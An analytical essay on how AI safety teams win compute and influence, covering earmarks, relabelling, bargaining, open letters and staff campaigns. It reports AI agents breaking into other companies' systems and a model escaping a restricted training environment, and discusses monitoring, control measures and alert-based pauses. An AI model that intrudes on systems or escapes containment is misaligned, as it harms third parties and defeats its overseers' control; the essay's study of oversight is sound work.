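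Publishing how much has been set aside can help prevent diversion. In Uganda, only 15 cents of each dollar of central government aid to schools originally reached them, because district officials kept the rest. The government then published the amounts and gave village councils the power to monitor the spending, and the schools' share rose to 85 cents. Local people knew how much the schools were due and had a reason to complain. Safety researchers would be well placed to monitor safety funding and compute in the same way if leadership told them how much they had been allocated.

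### When a minimum pulls spending down

In the worked example, a minimum of 50 had no effect on a company that already spent 60. Evidence from India suggests that it could even have reduced the company's spending. A 2013 law told companies above certain sizes to spend at least 2% of their average profits on social causes or explain why they had not. *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) examined the 100 largest companies. Those that had spent less than 2% spent more after the law took effect, but those that had spent more than 2% cut back towards it.

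Total spending in that group still rose. Rajgopal and Tantri, whose research Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022) summarises, found instead that total spending fell, and that companies which had voluntarily spent more than 2% cut their social spending by 33%. The two pairs of researchers used different samples and periods, so the effect on the total remains in doubt, but both found that the generous companies cut back.

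Rajgopal and Tantri's explanation is that giving stopped being a sign of virtue once the law required it. One executive said that boards no longer discussed what to do, only "does it count as CSR" (corporate social responsibility). An AI company that now uses 6% of its research compute for safety may do so partly to attract researchers who care about safety. If a rule required every AI company to use at least 5%, the company would get less credit for its 6% and might decide that 5% was enough.

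### Other ways round an earmark

Relabelling means applying the safety label to work that would have happened anyway. OpenAI raised this suspicion when it said that its 20% pledge covered safety efforts across the company. The best measurement of relabelling comes from a Chinese tax scheme. Before 2008, a company that spent at least 5% of its revenue on research and development could pay tax at 15% instead of 33%; the government later set thresholds of 3%, 4% and 6%, depending on the company's size. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that many companies reported just enough research spending to qualify. These companies' other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the same thresholds, which suggests that they had reclassified ordinary costs as research.

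Chen and colleagues estimated that 24.2% of the reported research was relabelled, even though applicants had to undergo a special audit. The rest was real, and the scheme did increase research. If the imaginary AI company reported 200 units of safety work and relabelled the same fraction, about 152 units would be real, 92 more than leadership wanted to spend. Chen and colleagues also suggest that a company might relabel because its sales had grown faster than expected, leaving its research share too low. An AI company whose new data centre opened early could be tempted to relabel for a similar reason, since the share of its compute going to safety would suddenly fall.

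Leadership can also provide everything it promised, but late. In Gan's model of an AI company, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every later risk, so the later the knowledge arrives, the less risk it reduces. Suppose a company faces the same risk each month for 18 months, and one research result would halve it. A result at the end of month 3 removes the equivalent of seven and a half months of risk, while the same result at the end of month 12 removes only three.

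However, an executive may have honest reasons for waiting. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that extra time is worth most late in the process, when risks are higher and stronger AI systems can help with the research. In Gan's own model, early spending is better only if safety research does not become much more productive as AI improves. Both rest on untested assumptions. Staff can at least ask leadership to write down how much compute will come later and when, since an executive who is only stalling will be reluctant to commit to either.

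A safety team may be given inferior chips, as Superalignment reportedly was. It may also be given interruptible chips, which the company can take back whenever another job needs them, and the time lost this way is harder to see. If a training run saves its progress every six hours, each interruption loses three hours of work on average, so two interruptions a day waste about a quarter of the team's time on the chips. Interruptions hardly affect thousands of short, independent tests, which a sensible company would run on its spare capacity, but they seriously disrupt long experiments on the strongest models. Those experiments may also need many fast chips working together.

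A team may have good chips but too few people to use them. Suppose leadership reserves 200 units of compute for safety but freezes hiring, so the team can use only 80. Leadership can then lend the other 120 to product teams and cite the idle capacity as proof that the reserve was too large. The Chinese scheme guarded against a version of this by requiring that research staff make up at least 10% of a company's workforce, although Chen and his coauthors note that tax authorities had trouble checking who did what. AI agents may ease the staff shortage, but somebody on the safety team still has to choose the questions and judge the answers.

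Leadership can also fund only the safety topics that help sell products. Customers will pay for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes or resists abuse, and work on either may be excellent safety research. They have much less reason to pay for a study of whether a future model might deceive its developers. A company could meet a generous minimum for safety work with the first kind of research and drop the second.

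Something similar happened when American states earmarked lottery money for higher education. *Supplement or Supplant?* (2020) found that state funding for colleges and universities rose by about 5%. Merit-based scholarships rose by 135%, while need-based aid fell by about 12%. The money stayed within higher education but moved away from poorer students. In an article for Brookings, the same researchers noted that few, if any, safeguards required states to add to existing spending rather than replace it.

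Indian companies also seem to have favoured causes that served the business. After the law took effect, fewer of the affected companies spent anything on advertising, perhaps because they used charitable projects to promote themselves instead. Rajgopal and Tantri found that the generous companies did the reverse, cutting their social spending and advertising more. Both findings make sense if companies treat charity and advertising as partial substitutes.

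### Research that serves both safety and capabilities

Honest people can disagree about what counts as safety work. OpenAI's Superalignment plan included AI models that help people judge the work of other models. A model that does this well can catch a dangerous mistake, but it can also supply the feedback that makes the next model more capable. The AI Futures Project expects most research to serve both safety and capabilities in this way, and points out that companies know more about their own work than regulators do.

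Suppose a team uses 30 units on tests for deception, which have no obvious commercial use, and 40 on an automated judge, which has both safety and commercial uses. Counting only pure safety work, as Anthropic's method would, gives 30 units. Counting by the researchers' intentions gives 70 if they built the judge for safety reasons, and splitting mixed work evenly gives 50. Someone could use any of these methods honestly, but leadership will be tempted to choose whichever gives the largest number, especially just before a report is due.

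To judge fungibility, it is more useful to ask whether leadership would have funded the work without the earmark. If it wanted the automated judge for its products anyway, counting the judge towards a safety minimum adds nothing, however much the judge improves safety. This is also the hardest question to answer from outside. Feyzioglu and his coauthors describe how donors use a country's past budgets to estimate what it would have spent without aid, and how the method fails when the country's income swings from year to year. The method would work even less well for an AI company whose compute doubles in months.

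This ambiguity is a reason to start with a small requirement. The AI Futures Project proposes that a company first set aside about 5% of its compute for safety, which is low enough to do little harm if the company effectively spent it all on capabilities. Regulators would raise the figure, perhaps to 25%, only once the requirement seemed to produce safety progress without much progress in capabilities.

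### The case for flexibility

A fixed share can waste resources. Gan assumes that, at a company's starting share, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute because researchers can learn from studying models already in use. The other half is assumed to have diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The true figure could be higher or lower, but at some point additional chips will do more good elsewhere.

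Leadership may also know of better uses for resources set aside for safety. A company preparing to release a risky model might do more for safety by strengthening its defences against theft or by delaying the launch, which takes no safety compute. In a related argument about slowing down AI development, the AI Futures Project expects a well-run limit on risk to work better than a constant limit on the share of compute used for capabilities research. Unlike a compute limit, a risk limit would reward a company for withdrawing a misaligned model or choosing a safer design. The group admits that its preferred system needs competent assessors, and that companies would press them for favourable verdicts.

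By contrast, Gan found that committing in advance to a constant share for safety had little downside across the cases he tested, unless the safety work also advanced capabilities. This supports earmarks, but the model assumes that outsiders can observe how a company uses its compute and that the company has no aims of its own. It therefore doesn't show how a fixed share would fare against leaders trying to evade it.

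Whether leaders' discretion serves safety better than a fixed earmark depends on how much the need for safety work varies and how far leaders undervalue it. Suppose a company needs 40 units of safety compute in a quiet quarter and 160 in a quarter when a new model behaves alarmingly, and the two are equally likely. A fixed earmark of 100 units is 60 too many in the first case and 60 too few in the second. Leaders who recognise the need but always provide 30% less than it requires will allocate 28 or 112 units. They fall short by 30 units on average, which is half the fixed earmark's average error. Their average error stays smaller than the earmark's as long as they fall short by less than 60%.

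If needs range only from 80 to 120, the fixed rule is wrong by just 20, and leaders beat it only if they stay within 20% of what is required. The comparison also shifts toward the fixed rule if too little safety work does more damage than too much. If needs are again 40 and 160, but each missing unit does three times as much harm as a wasted one, leaders must stay within 40% of what is required to beat the rule, rather than within 60%. Discretion is therefore better when needs vary widely and leaders broadly share the staff's aims, as rushed leaders may, while an earmark is better when needs are steady or leaders care little about safety.

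A low minimum with discretion above it can improve on both. With a minimum of 40 units, the leaders who gave 28 and 112 would give 40 and 112, and no chips would sit idle. But they might drift down to the minimum, like the generous Indian companies. The safety team would then get 40 units every quarter, including the one when it needed 160.

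## Winning resources by persuasion, bargaining and cheap measures

Most safety staff have no guaranteed share of resources that they can enforce, so they have to get chips, colleagues and time from people who want to use those resources for something else. Some try to change leadership's mind, some offer something in return, and some ask for so little that no one objects. Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI models safely even if the models are untrustworthy. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he considered how much a few people could achieve by asking for little.

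### Ten people in an unwilling company

Shlegeris imagines an AI company where ten employees are seriously worried about a catastrophe caused by misaligned models. The company talks about AI risk in general but does not take this danger very seriously, and it is in a hurry, so its leadership is both indifferent and rushed in the terms used earlier. Shlegeris calls the situation "scarily plausible" and complains that too much planning assumes a responsible company with a comfortable lead.

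The ten could gather concrete evidence of danger to try to win over their colleagues. They could also put safety measures in place around the company's models, or do alignment research toward a model that people could more safely rely on. Shlegeris concentrates on the safety measures. He assumes that the company, like many startups, is a "do-ocracy", where whoever does a job largely decides how to do it. This gives the ten some freedom but very little political capital. They keep their jobs only as long as the company finds it easier to leave them alone than to fire them.

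Safety staff will have few chips, so their measures must use little compute. The measures must also cause colleagues little trouble, because the company will drop anything that makes other people's work harder. Applying Aghion and Tirole's model to compute budgets, and counting engineers' irritation as a further drawback, leads to a similar conclusion. The team can still build something complicated if only the team has to deal with the complexity. For example, a system that reviews AI agents' actions afterwards may take months to build but ask almost nothing of the engineers who use the agents. A rule that engineers must get approval before starting an agent might prevent more harm, but it would annoy them every day.

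Shlegeris also expects many more worried people outside the company than inside it. The outsiders can develop techniques in advance that the ten can adopt with few resources. If the careless company leads the field, he suggests more responsible rivals may do best to produce safety research it can use. If several companies are about equally advanced, the ten should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own company and leave general research to people elsewhere.

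The post drew much criticism from readers who knew large technology companies. Rohin, a commenter who had worked at Google, thought that "approximately zero useful things" could be done without disturbing someone's workflow, because even finding out what other teams are doing means bothering them. He made a partial exception for reviewing the company's internal use of AI after the fact, especially if the analysis also produced information the company wanted. Someone replied that he was generalising from Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most.

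Other commenters pointed out that the company might isolate its teams from one another, or stop hiring people who worry about misalignment if they kept causing problems. It might also have AI do most of the work and give its most important project to a small trusted group that excludes the ten. This has become easier to imagine since 2025, because AI agents now do much more of the leading companies' research. Several commenters doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would get much done, and one of the scenario's defenders agreed that some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill.

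### The dispute over their share of compute

Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the whole company's compute, but commenters also proposed 1% and 0.3%. The 1% comes from headcount, since ten people at a company with about 1,000 researchers would get 1% of the compute if the researchers shared it equally.

The commenter who made this calculation had nevertheless persuaded Shlegeris to use a higher figure. Some requests from the ten would look reasonable to almost anybody, such as monitoring how the company uses its own models or training a model to give better forecasts and advice. Managers who don't care about misalignment might still approve these, which could raise the team's share to 3%.

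Rohin also started at 1% but then lowered his estimate. He reasoned that safety researchers would need less compute than the average researcher because they do not train the company's largest models. Leadership would also tend to see their work as less useful than other researchers' work, since otherwise those researchers would already be doing it. He guessed 0.3%, or about 1% if the ten were unusually capable. He did not think the disagreement mattered much, because he believed a team could do useful safety work with 0.3%.

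All of these figures start from an imagined company and are adjusted up or down by guesswork. Another commenter objected that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised to Superalignment. Whether that is true depends on how fast the company's compute grows. In the earlier illustration, where compute triples every year, 3% of the four-year total is 120 unit-years, while a fixed fifth of the original capacity is 80. If compute only doubles each year, 3% is 45 unit-years, which is less than the promised fifth.

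Superalignment's experience is the closest thing to a real test. Its roughly 25 members reportedly received 1% to 2% of an unclear total, which would be 0.4% to 0.8% for a team of ten at the same rate per person. This crude comparison suggests that 1% would be a good result for ten people without a public promise or a cofounder behind them.

### Trading safety against usefulness

Besides using compute, safety work can slow engineers down through monitoring or delay a launch with an extra test. In June 2026 Shlegeris explained how he puts such burdens on a single scale, in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In this model a company can make its AI safer by making it less useful, but leadership will give up only so much usefulness. If leadership and safety staff disagree, "usefulness" means whatever leadership wants from the AI, and "safety" means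 what the staff think reduces the danger.

The staff can then look for measures that buy more safety at the same cost, or try to increase the amount of usefulness leadership will sacrifice. Suppose three measures are available, with invented costs and benefits:

| Measure | Slowdown to the company's work | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing agents' actions | 1% | 3 points |
| Extra testing | 2% | 4 points |
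| Stronger isolation of models | 4% | 6 points |

If leadership will accept a slowdown of 3%, the best choice is review and testing, which together remove 7 points of risk. If staff persuade leadership to accept 5%, they can have review and isolation, which remove 9 points. Review and isolation would also fit within the original 3% if researchers found a way to halve the slowdown from isolation. Staff who have little political influence can therefore use technical work as a substitute.

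Shlegeris thinks the model fits a rushed company whose leaders share the staff's aims. One odd implication is that anything that speeds up such a company's progress also lets it spend more on safety. He expects this effect to be weaker in practice, since advances soon spread to competitors.

The model also fits direct bargaining, in which employees have something leadership wants, such as their continued work. Leadership agrees to changes up to a certain total cost, and the staff choose the ones that remove the most risk for the money. Because they work at the company, the staff are also well placed to check that leadership carries out the changes.

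Evidence may achieve more than bargaining if leaders share the staff's values but think the danger is smaller. A leader who changes their mind is likely to be grateful, while one who has made a concession may want to take it back. In *Ryan Greenblatt's shortform*, Shlegeris's colleague Greenblatt doubted that ordinary employees could have much influence on Anthropic's high-stakes decisions by pressuring its leaders, but thought empirical evidence could change the leaders' views. Shlegeris is more cautious because he expects the evidence to remain confusing enough for companies to discredit some of it.

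The model fails when a company adopts safety measures to satisfy somebody else. Suppose regulators in the example can verify only whether the company does extra testing. Leadership will adopt the testing and may skip the review of agents' actions, even though review removes more risk per percentage point of slowdown. It may also adopt a measure that removes no risk, if the public finds it reassuring. In that case, leadership's willingness to devote more resources to "safety" helps the staff little unless they can steer those resources towards something useful.

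Staff then have to consider political feasibility, meaning how much influence and effort it would take to get the company to act. How much a measure reduces usefulness helps predict this, but Redwood Research cautions that it might not account for most of it. A request is also more likely to succeed if people can easily understand it, if an influential group likes it, and if outsiders can check whether the company has complied. Staff may therefore do better to ask for a measure that the security department also wants, even if it reduces usefulness more, than for one that nobody else understands.

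Shlegeris has become less enthusiastic about relying on ten insiders to carry out cheap measures. He worries that taking the companies' perspective led him to focus too much on using weak influence well and too little on achieving major changes. He now puts more weight on getting companies to make bigger sacrifices, though he still thinks a few insiders with cheap measures are reasonably likely to be an important source of safety.

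### The arguments staff use

*Selling Issues to Top Management* (Dutton and Ashford, 1993), a management paper, starts from the fact that executives can attend to only a few matters at a time. Employees lower down compete for that attention, and the paper calls their efforts "issue selling". A seller must decide how to frame the issue, which other concerns to attach it to, and whether to act alone or with allies, in public or in private, and through formal or informal channels. Pushing an unwelcome issue can damage the seller's credibility, which makes the next request harder. A safety team that wants chips for a test might present the test as protection against catastrophe. It might instead present the test as a way to avoid a late surprise that delays the launch, which connects it to something leadership already worries about.

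The best evidence about such efforts in AI companies comes from responsible AI, a broad name for work on the fairness, transparency, privacy and safety of AI systems. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies involving people in industry. More than 120 of them mentioned that companies often gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners described understaffed teams that had to work within budgets and deadlines set by product groups. Some had time for only superficial bias checks, and many met resistance from leadership when their work would cost money or delay a launch.

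The count covers studies, not companies, and most of the studies relied on interviews. People in almost any department may feel underfunded. But researchers have heard this complaint since 2019, even as companies created specialist jobs and formal procedures for responsible AI. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so the finding does not come only from critics outside the industry.

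Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) found something similar when they interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. Many companies acted mainly in response to outside pressure, such as bad publicity, and much of the work depended on individuals who took it on on top of their normal jobs. Such people can start a project without a budget, but it may stop when they leave or get tired.

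Practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed made four main arguments for getting more support. One was that responsible AI need not take much effort, particularly if the tools fit into engineers' existing routines and explain what to do about a bad result. This closely resembles Shlegeris's advice to choose measures that need few resources. However, tools that are easy to use are also easy to misuse. In one of the studies, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then tried to justify their model with the ones they had picked.

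Practitioners also appeal to long-term profit and reputation, arguing that responsible AI keeps customers' trust and reduces later legal costs. For many, this is one of the main ways to persuade leadership. But a company that funds this work for its reputation has little reason to fix problems nobody can see. Several studies described companies that adopted fairness or transparency tools largely for public relations. Many practitioners had noticed this, and said that arguments from profit were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change.

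Customer demand is a more immediate commercial argument. Two studies found that work on explaining AI systems' decisions gained support once leaders saw that customers wanted it. A sales manager who has lost a contract over the issue may be a better advocate than anyone on the responsible-AI team. But customers mostly ask about problems that affect them rather than risks to other people.

Finally, staff appeal to regulation, presenting the work as a condition of doing business in a regulated market. This works especially well in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments. Laws can help even before they take effect, and some companies created jobs and policies because they expected regulation. The danger is "symbolic compliance", Deng and colleagues' term for committees and paperwork that do not change a company's decisions. They cite the legal scholar Lauren Edelman's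 work on American employers, who responded to discrimination law by creating formal procedures. Courts then treated such procedures as evidence of good conduct even when little else had changed.

It is not clear which of these arguments works best, because only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments. The research mostly records what practitioners tried and what they believed had worked. If staff ask only for a test, leadership can pay for it and ignore the result. Staff can guard against such superficial compliance by tying the request to a decision, for example by asking before the test begins which results would delay the launch. Asking this will also help them learn more about leadership's intentions.

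### From fairness to catastrophic risk

Most of the studies examined older kinds of AI, such as systems that make predictions about people. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how well the findings apply to companies building the most advanced models, and they call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

The findings about budgets and deadlines probably do apply, because they come from competition inside companies more than from the subject of the work. A fixed launch date causes the same difficulty for a team that tests for dangerous abilities as for a team that tests for bias. Superalignment's members, much like the practitioners in the review, complained that product work came first.

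The same arguments are less certain to persuade leadership. A biased hiring system harms people who can complain, and laws against discrimination already apply to it. The catastrophes that safety staff fear have not happened, so the evidence is mostly tests and forecasts that a sceptical executive can dispute. Customer demand is a particularly weak argument, since much of the research on these risks does little for today's products. Regulation may be a stronger argument, but only if the law covers these risks.

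Executives at some leading AI companies publicly agree that AI could be extremely dangerous, and a catastrophe would hurt them as well as their customers. Safety staff can quote those statements when they ask for resources, which is an advantage that a fairness team may lack. Leaders can still agree about the danger and refuse.

The scarce resources also differ. The review mainly describes shortages of people, time and money, and a determined employee can make up for some of these by working late, but cannot supply ten thousand chips. Relying on enthusiasts is therefore likely to work less well for research on the most advanced models than it did for fairness, unless leadership at least gives them compute.

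### What came before OpenAI's monitoring

The Next Web reported that in August 2026 OpenAI's leadership accepted the 20% overhead of its expanded monitoring and said it would not bill customers for it. The new cost came at an awkward time. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, relayed reports that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth. Its revenue had risen from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, but its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion.

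OpenAI was already monitoring some of its models before the break-in at Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI, this earlier system focused on internal use of its strongest models and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI took a training service offline on 20 July, once it learned that agents had compromised its research systems, and later restored the service with restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release.

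On 7 August OpenAI concluded from early tests that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in the company's safety framework. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, not just in training and tests, and announced the changes on 18 August.

OpenAI was under pressure from several directions by then. Anthropic had disclosed three intrusions during its own safety tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute had reported unauthorised behaviour by both companies' models, according to Liu. Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026). Someone inside the company also seems to have backed the changes. In a public post quoted by thezvi, OpenAI employee Jason Wolfe thanked "Jakub", presumably the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,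 for being so vocal about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which of these pressures led OpenAI to expand its monitoring, or whether safety staff had asked for this before July. But OpenAI expanded the system only after its models had attacked another company, which fits Rakova and colleagues' description of companies as reacting to outside events. The pattern recurred when a research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September and OpenAI paused training again, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

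Incidents do not always have this effect. Anthropic had disclosed intrusions of its own but said in August that it did not need to slow down. Its safeguards may already have been better, or its leaders may have judged the danger differently. OpenAI also had a written threshold for cyber ability, so a worrying test result led to action instead of a new argument about whether it mattered.

With these changes, OpenAI gave up less than it first appeared to. The Next Web reported that in the week after 7 August, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number allocated to other classes rose by 17.2%. If the other classes had started with about three and a half times as many chips as Astra, their gain would have equalled Astra's loss. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI began rolling out Astra within weeks, and Altman had said that the training pause would mainly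 affect later releases. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety, but OpenAI did not say how much in its announcement.

Some people online suspected that the pause was marketing, or that companies might start to cite safety when a training run was going badly. Liu noted that outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference. The monitoring is harder to dismiss on these grounds than the pause because it keeps using resources, although the 20% figure is OpenAI's own estimate.

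Safety staff can still learn from the episode. OpenAI was able to build on a smaller monitoring system, which is a good reason to develop and test measures before leadership is willing to commit all the resources they need. Staff may also find it easier to win a restriction on one model if the company can use the chips for something else in the meantime. The measure met Redwood Research's conditions for political feasibility fairly well, since anyone could understand it after the Hugging Face attack and the security team had its own reasons to want it.

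Monitoring also gave safety staff some authority over other people's work. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This authority could be worth more than a somewhat larger compute budget, if leadership accepts the pauses.

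An incident mostly strengthens the case for measures that would have prevented it. After models broke out of a test, monitoring was an obvious response. Staff who want chips to study how to align much stronger models have a less direct argument, although OpenAI said it would now require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

### Whether a tolerated team only improves the company's image

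A company can benefit from having a safety team even if it ignores the team's advice. The team attracts recruits and gives executives something to cite when journalists or legislators ask about safety. Critics of focusing on measures that take few resources therefore argue that a team which never delays a release mainly protects the company's image. They can point to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which brought the company favourable attention in 2023 but lost its chips and was then disbanded once it needed a lot of compute.

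Defenders reply that both sides can gain from a bargain if each gives up something it values less than the other does. People who build AI models hate release delays but may mind much less about losing 5% of the company's compute. At a leading company, that is an enormous amount for safety researchers. The company gets good publicity, and the researchers can run experiments they could not run elsewhere. On this view, Superalignment was a poor bargain for OpenAI too, because the dispute over the promised chips hurt its reputation more than the announcement had helped it.

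The reply holds if the researchers do good work and somebody uses the results. Published research can help other companies even if the researchers' own company ignores it. But the reply leaves out the harm a team could do by reassuring people who would otherwise have demanded more. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the safety team reduces this by 1 percentage point, and a proposed law would reduce it by 2. The team does more harm than good only if its presence lowers the law's chance of passing by more than 50 percentage points, which seems unlikely. If the team reduces the risk by only 0.2 points, however, it does more harm than good if it lowers the law's chance of passing by more than 10 points.

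The objection is therefore strongest against weak teams with a high public profile. Staff can judge how far it applies to them by asking whether the company uses their measures on its most important models, and whether their findings have ever changed a decision that leadership cared about. OpenAI's 30-minute rule could provide such evidence if the company published how often an alert led to a pause and how often executives overruled one.

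## Putting pressure on leadership: joint demands, disclosure and resignation

Safety staff who have argued for resources and lost can still put pressure on leadership by threatening to leave, organising with colleagues at other companies, reporting what they know to the authorities or the public, or resigning. They risk losing their jobs or shares by doing any of these, and leadership can often satisfy the critics without giving a safety team more chips.

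### When complaint works

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation that is getting worse by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and trying to change it, which he called voice. Managers pay more attention to complaints from people who could easily leave. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its most energetic critics. Hirschman's starting example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The customers who would have complained loudest had switched to lorries, and the railway could rely on public money to cover its losses.

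An invented case shows how much a team can lose this way. Suppose 20 safety researchers ask for chips that leadership values at 50 units, and each resignation would cost the company 10 units in lost work and recruitment. Ten of them care a great deal, and each has a 50% chance of leaving if leadership refuses. The other ten each have a 10% chance. The expected cost of refusing is:

10 × 0.5 × 10 + 10 × 0.1 × 10 = 60

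Leadership should therefore hand over the chips. But if the ten committed researchers had already resigned over an earlier dispute, the team would have lost half its members and five-sixths of its bargaining power. Leadership would then lose only 10 units by refusing, and the remaining staff would get nothing.

Hirschman argues that loyalty keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives them time to press for change from within. Loyalty can also make a threat to resign more convincing, because managers know that a loyal employee would not make one lightly, though an employee who would never leave cannot credibly threaten to.

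### Whose departure would hurt

The researchers AI companies most fear losing mostly build models. In October 2026, *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) carried an Axios report that a small group of elite researchers had extraordinary influence inside OpenAI and other leading companies. Any deal the companies struck with the US government or with one another would also have to satisfy these researchers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) relayed reports that recruiters had offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars in pay. Some also had favourable terms for earning their shares and considerable freedom to discuss their work in public.

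Safety researchers' threats to resign may be much less effective. If leadership thinks their work slows the company down, it could even see their departure as a benefit, unless it drew press attention. The loss of 10 units per resignation in the example would then be close to zero, or even a gain. The safety researchers' influence would depend on whether the hard-to-replace model builders also cared about safety and would object if the safety team lost its chips. A safety team therefore has good reason to persuade colleagues in other departments that safety matters, even those with no say over its budget.

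AI systems that do research could weaken the bargaining position of all staff. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), some researchers worry that their bargaining power will shrink as AI does more of the development of new models. If AI agents could replace half of what each departing researcher did, the threat in the example would fall from 60 units to 30, and leadership would keep its chips. Leadership could also give agents the tasks that its staff refused to do.

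But staff's bargaining power need not fall as fast as AI's share of the work rises. Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, but a person who directs many agents may be harder to replace than one who works alone. A company in a close race also loses more from each month it spends finding a successor. For now, automation probably moves bargaining power from junior staff to the few people who choose research directions and judge the results. If AI systems learn to do that too, those people will also lose bargaining power. Staff who have influence today should therefore prefer something lasting, such as a reserved pool of chips, to a generous allocation for one quarter.

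### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026 employees of several AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), 1,134 people signed on the first day, all of them employees of companies building frontier models. A day later Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the number had passed 1,200 and that the signatories included senior executives.

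The letter was easy for leaders to support because the employees were not asking their employers to slow down at once or to spend more on safety research. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it. OpenAI responded with a statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world might one day need to pace AI development and that the company hoped to contribute to government-led work on how to do so.

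A letter of this kind suits a problem that one company's staff cannot solve by pressing their own managers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by pushing ahead, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all held back. Leaders who share their staff's fears may refuse to slow down for this reason alone. When employees of rival companies sign the same request, each company's leaders learn that their competitors face similar pressure, though only an enforceable agreement would remove the temptation to cheat.

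In September Amodei called for a slowdown. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment (quoted in PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). Altman backed the plan. The letter may have helped bring this about, but Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, nearly eight weeks before the letter. OpenAI had also disclosed, a week before the letter, that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. No company appears to have announced a larger share of resources for safety in response to the letter.

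### Disputes inside OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI employees won a more definite concession that autumn. The company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had committed $50 million to Leading the Future, a political network that opposes strict AI regulation, and had paid half of it. Brockman abandoned the remaining $25 million after a staff campaign against the donations, which Lovely (2026) describes in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, using internal Slack messages. Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026) attributed his decision in its headline to fear that talented staff would leave for Anthropic.

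If that explanation is right, the episode closely fits Hirschman's theory. The staff complained from inside, and a rival willing to hire them made their complaint hard to ignore. They also made a specific request, and could use federal filings to check whether Brockman kept his word. The sum was large even in American politics, since the network's main fundraising committee had reported receipts of $75.8 million through June. But the money was the Brockmans' own, and OpenAI could concede without moving any chips from product work to safety.

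The dispute at Anthropic became public when Jacob Coxon resigned in September, after four months at the company, and gave up his shares. He had worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. In a post on X, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that several current employees, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed. They were supporting his description of the danger more than criticizing a particular decision by Anthropic, whose chief executive was about to say something similar.

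By November the worry had spread to unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and found many employees at both companies who no longer believed their strongest models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff also debated keeping such models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Safety teams need time as much as chips, but a company that delays a release can use the extra weeks for safety testing or for training the next model, and neither company specified which in its response.

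### What happened at Google in 2018

The best-known earlier campaign by technology workers concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel its work on the project and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended the following March. A week later Google published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

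The campaign against Maven changed what Google's engineers worked on, and conditions favored it. The contract was small compared with Google's other business, AI specialists could easily find jobs elsewhere, and everyone could see whether Google had renewed. The effect was limited, though, because Google finished the existing contract, the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, and Google removed the ban on weapons work from its principles in February 2025.

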